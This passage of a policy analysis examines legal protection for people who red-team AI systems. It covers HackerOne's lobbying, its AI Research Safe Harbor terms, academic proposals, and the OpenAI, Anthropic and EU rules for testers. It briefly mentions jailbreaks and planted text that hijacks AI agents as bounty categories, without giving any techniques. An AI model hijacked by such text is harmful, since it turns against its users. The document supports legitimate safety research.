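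She also asked the department to encourage government, companies and civil society to agree on how independent testers should behave and report AI flaws. A 2015 law gives organisations broad protection from liability when they share information about cybersecurity threats, and her remaining request was for similar arrangements for information about AI trustworthiness. The department could change its charging policy by itself, but new protection from liability would probably need an act of Congress.

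In October 2024 HackerOne issued a press release headed "HackerOne Applauds DOJ's Actions to Protect Good Faith Research on AI". Nicole Argentieri, the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, had said in a speech that the department was revising its Vulnerability Disclosure Framework to cover AI systems (HackerOne, 2024). This was less than the headline implies, because the framework is guidance for organisations that want to set up a vulnerability disclosure programme. Better guidance can help a company make clear what testing it permits, and so protect researchers who follow its rules. But it doesn't tell prosecutors whom to charge, and it does little for someone who tests a company without such a programme.

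Cohen asked again a year later in HackerOne's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 27 October. She wrote that "no action has yet been taken" to protect broader AI research and urged the office to lead an effort across government agencies, including the Justice Department.

The request had hardly changed, but HackerOne now argued for it differently. In 2023 it had cited President Biden's executive order on AI and warned that AI could worsen racial discrimination in housing. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and by the autumn the White House was asking which regulations held AI back. Cohen now presented legal uncertainty as a barrier to innovation and to the adoption of AI. She said researchers should test for problems such as unintended outcomes and toxic content, but did not mention discrimination,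 which she had listed in her 2024 letter to the Justice Department.

### Does HackerOne's own interest matter?

Wider legal protection would bring HackerOne more researchers and would probably make customers more comfortable with AI red teaming. It would also help HackerOne directly when its researchers find a flaw in a model that the customer doesn't own. At the copyright hearing, Englund objected that the exemption wasn't limited to non-commercial users.

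Legal protection would most help researchers who test AI systems without an invitation, since HackerOne's paid researchers already have the customer's permission. HackerOne earns nothing from uninvited testers unless they also work through its platform, and stronger rights for them could even make its invitations slightly less valuable.

In its reply comments of March 2024, HackerOne argued that paid programmes are not a substitute for legal protection. A model's developer may offer a bounty for finding bias, while other companies run the same model on their own platforms and take no part. A researcher with the developer's permission could then still be at legal risk when testing the model on those platforms. Perlmutter found that HackerOne had provided no evidence for this argument. The risk is still plausible, because a company offering a bounty can only authorise tests of systems it has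 the right to open up.

Some support for an exemption came from people who don't sell testing. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the hearing that more than 350 people had signed an open letter asking for protection for independent AI research. Longpre's own lab had considered testing a company's models but worried about legal liability, and the company never replied to the lab's email. Englund answered that the letter was about terms of service and didn't mention Section 1201. Perlmutter later found much the same weakness in the evidence as a whole. Still, Longpre's first-hand account of researchers hesitating over a particular project carries more weight than HackerOne's general statements that the law has a chilling effect.

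## What does HackerOne's own AI safe harbor promise?

In January 2026, with neither federal protection in place, HackerOne published the AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of terms that its customers can adopt. An organisation that adopts them authorises good-faith research on its AI systems and promises not to take legal action over that research. Cohen told Johnson that industry needed to do the same groundwork for AI testing that had helped security researchers win the Justice Department's support before its 2022 charging policy.

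The new statement builds on the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a short standard text for security research that HackerOne (2022) launched in November 2022. Kayak, GitLab and Yahoo tried it first, according to Computer Weekly. HackerOne now turns on the Gold Standard by default for every new programme, and customers have to ask to opt out. Customers have to turn on the AI statement themselves in their settings, and they need HackerOne's help to turn it off again. They can adopt either statement or both.

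### The statement clause by clause

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith AI research as using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Researchers must design their work to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. The words "unintended outcome" are important because HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* covers only security flaws and vulnerabilities. Its wording is almost the same as the 2022 charging policy's, so it has the gap that Cohen had complained about to the Justice Department.

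The two statements also differ in two smaller ways. The Gold Standard protects only people who access a computer "solely" for good-faith research, and the AI statement drops that word, which helps anyone with mixed motives. But the Gold Standard accepts research that benefits a whole class of devices or services, while the AI statement mentions only the system under test and its users. A test of a hiring tool mainly benefits job applicants, who may never use the tool. An adopter would probably accept such a test, but the wording doesn't clearly cover it.

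The first of the adopter's three promises is to exempt good-faith research, "on a limited basis", from any restriction in its terms of service or usage policy that might interfere. The statement doesn't explain the limit, but presumably the exemption covers only the research, not the person's other use of the service. The Gold Standard is more direct and waives any restriction that conflicts with the standard.

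The adopter also promises not to sue or report researchers, even if they bypass technical protections on an AI system in scope. This waives any claims it might have under DMCA Section 1201. The adopter can't stop a prosecutor from bringing a case under the CFAA, but the prosecutor would struggle to prove unauthorised access if the owner had publicly authorised the research.

If someone else takes legal action against a researcher, the adopter will take steps to make known that the researcher was doing good-faith research, but only if the researcher asks and only as far as the adopter has the information. Under the Gold Standard, the adopter makes the same promise without those two conditions. Neither statement includes an offer to pay for a lawyer or cover damages.

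Finally, the AI statement gives examples of conduct that may not qualify, which the Gold Standard doesn't:

- refusing to hand over findings without payment
- doing unnecessary damage or taking sensitive data
- reverse engineering, training or copying an AI system to make a competing product.

The third example protects the adopter's business more than the public. A researcher who trains a small copy of a model to study its weaknesses should still qualify, because the copy isn't a competing product. A researcher who works for a rival developer would be wise to ask first, as the statement advises in unclear cases.

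### An example: a retailer's chatbot

Suppose a clothing retailer's shopping assistant runs on another company's language model. A researcher talks to it under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds, finds that some names get smaller discounts, and reports this through the retailer's HackerOne programme.

If the retailer has adopted only the Gold Standard, the researcher is probably unprotected, because the researcher hasn't bypassed a security control and unequal discounts aren't a security flaw in the usual sense. If the retailer's terms forbid false names, it hasn't clearly waived that rule either. The Gold Standard would apply if the researcher had instead found a way to make the assistant reveal other customers' orders.

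Unequal discounts fairly clearly count as an unintended outcome under the AI statement, assuming the retailer didn't intend them. The research must also promote the safety of the system or its users. The statement doesn't define safety, but HackerOne counts bias as an AI safety problem, and the shoppers are the users. The retailer would therefore excuse the false names and promise not to sue.

The company that developed the model has promised nothing, because the statement covers only systems that the retailer owns or controls. The researcher's risk is probably small while they use only the retailer's chat window, since they may never have accepted the developer's terms. The risk grows if they try to find out whether the bias comes from the model or from the retailer's instructions. The obvious test is to ask the model the same questions directly, which usually means opening an account with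 the developer and accepting its terms. If the developer then sued, the retailer could at most confirm that the original research was in good faith.

Even the original test leaves some doubt, because the statement doesn't define "AI system". A lawyer could argue about where the retailer's system ends and the developer's begins.

### What the text leaves open

The three promises apply to research "reported to us while this program is active". Read literally, they don't cover a researcher who finds nothing and files no report, or one who reports after the programme closes. Either researcher could point to the statement's opening sentence, which calls good-faith AI research authorised without these conditions. The Gold Standard also requires an active programme and a good-faith effort to follow its guidelines, but not a report.

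Adopting the AI statement doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could display the badge without listing any AI system among the assets it wants researchers to test.

Neither statement mentions account suspension. An adopter could keep every promise and still ban the researcher, and Perlmutter considered such bans the real obstacle to research on online AI services. The AI statement doesn't mention publication either. A researcher who wants to publish has to check the programme's other rules, which may require the company's consent.

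In its guidance to customers, HackerOne tells organisations not to decide by themselves whether someone acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree, and look to best practice if they can't. HackerOne also says an organisation shouldn't withdraw protection later because of a disagreement. The statement contains neither rule and names nobody to settle disputes, so an adopter could ignore this advice without breaching it. HackerOne wrote these passages about security research, although the same page introduces both statements.

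HackerOne's guidance warns against making protection depend on terms that researchers accept when they submit a report, because that leaves the status of their earlier work uncertain. But the AI statement's reporting condition creates much the same uncertainty.

These statements may also protect the organisations that adopt them. HackerOne points out that some privacy laws distinguish between authorised and unauthorised access to data. If a researcher comes across personal data, clear authorisation may help the company show that it hasn't suffered a reportable data breach.

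### The academic proposal of March 2024

Nearly two years before HackerOne's statement, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI developers to give researchers more protection. They reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, and found that the existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

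The group knew that four of the companies had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney. It kept most of the details private to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check those cases. Its wider account of researchers' difficulties came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They acknowledged that this left out people who had been too worried to start, so the account can't be used to measure how much research never happened.

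They proposed two promises. The legal one is very close to what HackerOne later published. Under it, a developer would treat the research as authorised, make no DMCA claim, waive its terms for the research, and speak up for the researcher if someone else sued. The resemblance isn't surprising, since the group cited the Gold Standard as one basis for its proposal. Like HackerOne's statement, the promise couldn't protect anyone from criminal charges. The paper notes that generating certain kinds of images can be a crime in some places, even for testing.

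The other promise, a "technical safe harbor", has no counterpart in HackerOne's statement. A developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would provide an appeals process and restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It would also have independent reviewers consider requests for access, and wouldn't block research merely because the results might hurt the company. Longpre and colleagues found that developers' terms at the time let the companies close accounts without justification or appeal.

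Attackers can also claim to be researchers, so the group suggested letting universities and non-profit organisations vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans beforehand. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff could compare its activity with the registered plan, and an independent reviewer could hear any appeal. Both versions favour people who belong to a recognised institution, so they would suit academics better than the many independent researchers who find bugs through HackerOne.

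The paper acknowledges that it doesn't fully address the counterarguments and that the effect on misuse needs more study. HackerOne's narrower statement is easier for a company to accept because the company can still ban anyone it distrusts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer now

After reading an early draft of the academics' paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The academics considered this the closest of the seven to a full legal safe harbor, though they found its scope unclear.

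OpenAI's bug bounty has also widened. When it opened in April 2023, it excluded problems with model behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Bugcrowd, which runs it, said safety issues weren't separate bugs that a company could fix directly. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public bounty for safety problems that aren't security vulnerabilities. It covers, for example, planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. General jailbreaks remain out of scope. Discriminatory answers aren't listed, but they might qualify case by case if they led directly to harm and OpenAI could take specific steps to fix them.

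OpenAI's announcement of its new bounty doesn't mention legal protection. SecurityWeek reports that the programme follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with several additions. OpenAI's disclosure page also refers researchers to its bounty rules. The new bounty covers ways to evade account suspensions and bans, but OpenAI doesn't promise in the announcement to leave testers' accounts open.

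Anthropic has changed less. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models, and its HackerOne bounty excludes jailbreaks. The policy's safe harbor applies to research that follows the policy, so it is unclear whether someone who emails Anthropic a jailbreak, as the company asks, has any protection. People in its paid jailbreak programmes are in a different position because Anthropic has asked them to attack its filters.

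Under the bounty's May 2026 terms, Anthropic still decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher made a good-faith effort. The academics had criticised this discretion in 2024, and HackerOne's guidance advises against it. Anthropic promises not to take legal action, but it doesn't declare the research authorised, waive its usage policy or offer to speak up for researchers if others sue them. It also requires researchers to obey all applicable laws, which is awkward when those laws are unclear.

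Anthropic is more generous about changes to its policy, since the old terms continue to apply to vulnerabilities that researchers have already disclosed. It also supports researchers' right to publish what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. But researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone else, and the terms set no deadline for giving it.

Europe has gone further on both bans and publication. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* is for developers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples. Companies that sign it agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their models, and not to take "any legal or technical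 retaliation" against them for testing or for publishing the results. A ban in response to a critical study would presumably count as technical retaliation.

Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the model, mishandle confidential user data, seriously endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This comes close to the technical safe harbor that the academics wanted. But developers choose the evaluators under criteria they publish themselves, so an uninvited tester can't rely on this protection.

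### Who has adopted HackerOne's statement?

There is no public count of organisations that have adopted the AI statement. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it launched the statement on 20 January. Each adopter's programme page carries a badge, so researchers can check programmes one at a time, but they can't see private programmes they haven't been invited to.

The nearest available figure is for the Gold Standard. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an AI hacking tool, found it on 171 of the 590 programmes visible to a logged-in researcher, or 29%. The figure needs some caution because pwnkit keeps its data private, and the page, dated 6 May, describes an 11 May change to HackerOne's rules as if it had already happened. If it is roughly right, most of these programmes still lacked the Gold Standard three and a half years after its launch, though many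 of the remaining 71% may offer protection through safe harbors of their own. The AI statement is newer and isn't on by default, so probably fewer programmes have it.

No major AI developer appears to have announced that it has adopted the AI statement. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy from 7 May 2026, the fields for both safe harbors are empty. The record for an older Anthropic disclosure programme, which closed to new reports that day, lists the Gold Standard but not the AI statement. This suggests that Anthropic, one of HackerOne's best-known AI customers, still hadn't adopted the statement more than three months after its launch, though an empty field isn't proof and Anthropic could have adopted it since.

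IBM (2025) has its own policy, whose definition of good-faith security research closely resembles the Gold Standard's but also requires researchers to avoid harming IBM. The policy covers security flaws and vulnerabilities, so a researcher who found that a Granite model gave biased answers couldn't safely rely on it. HackerOne's badge doesn't apply to OpenAI's bounties on Bugcrowd, though OpenAI could put similar promises in its own terms. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had answered Johnson's request for comment when his article on the launch appeared.
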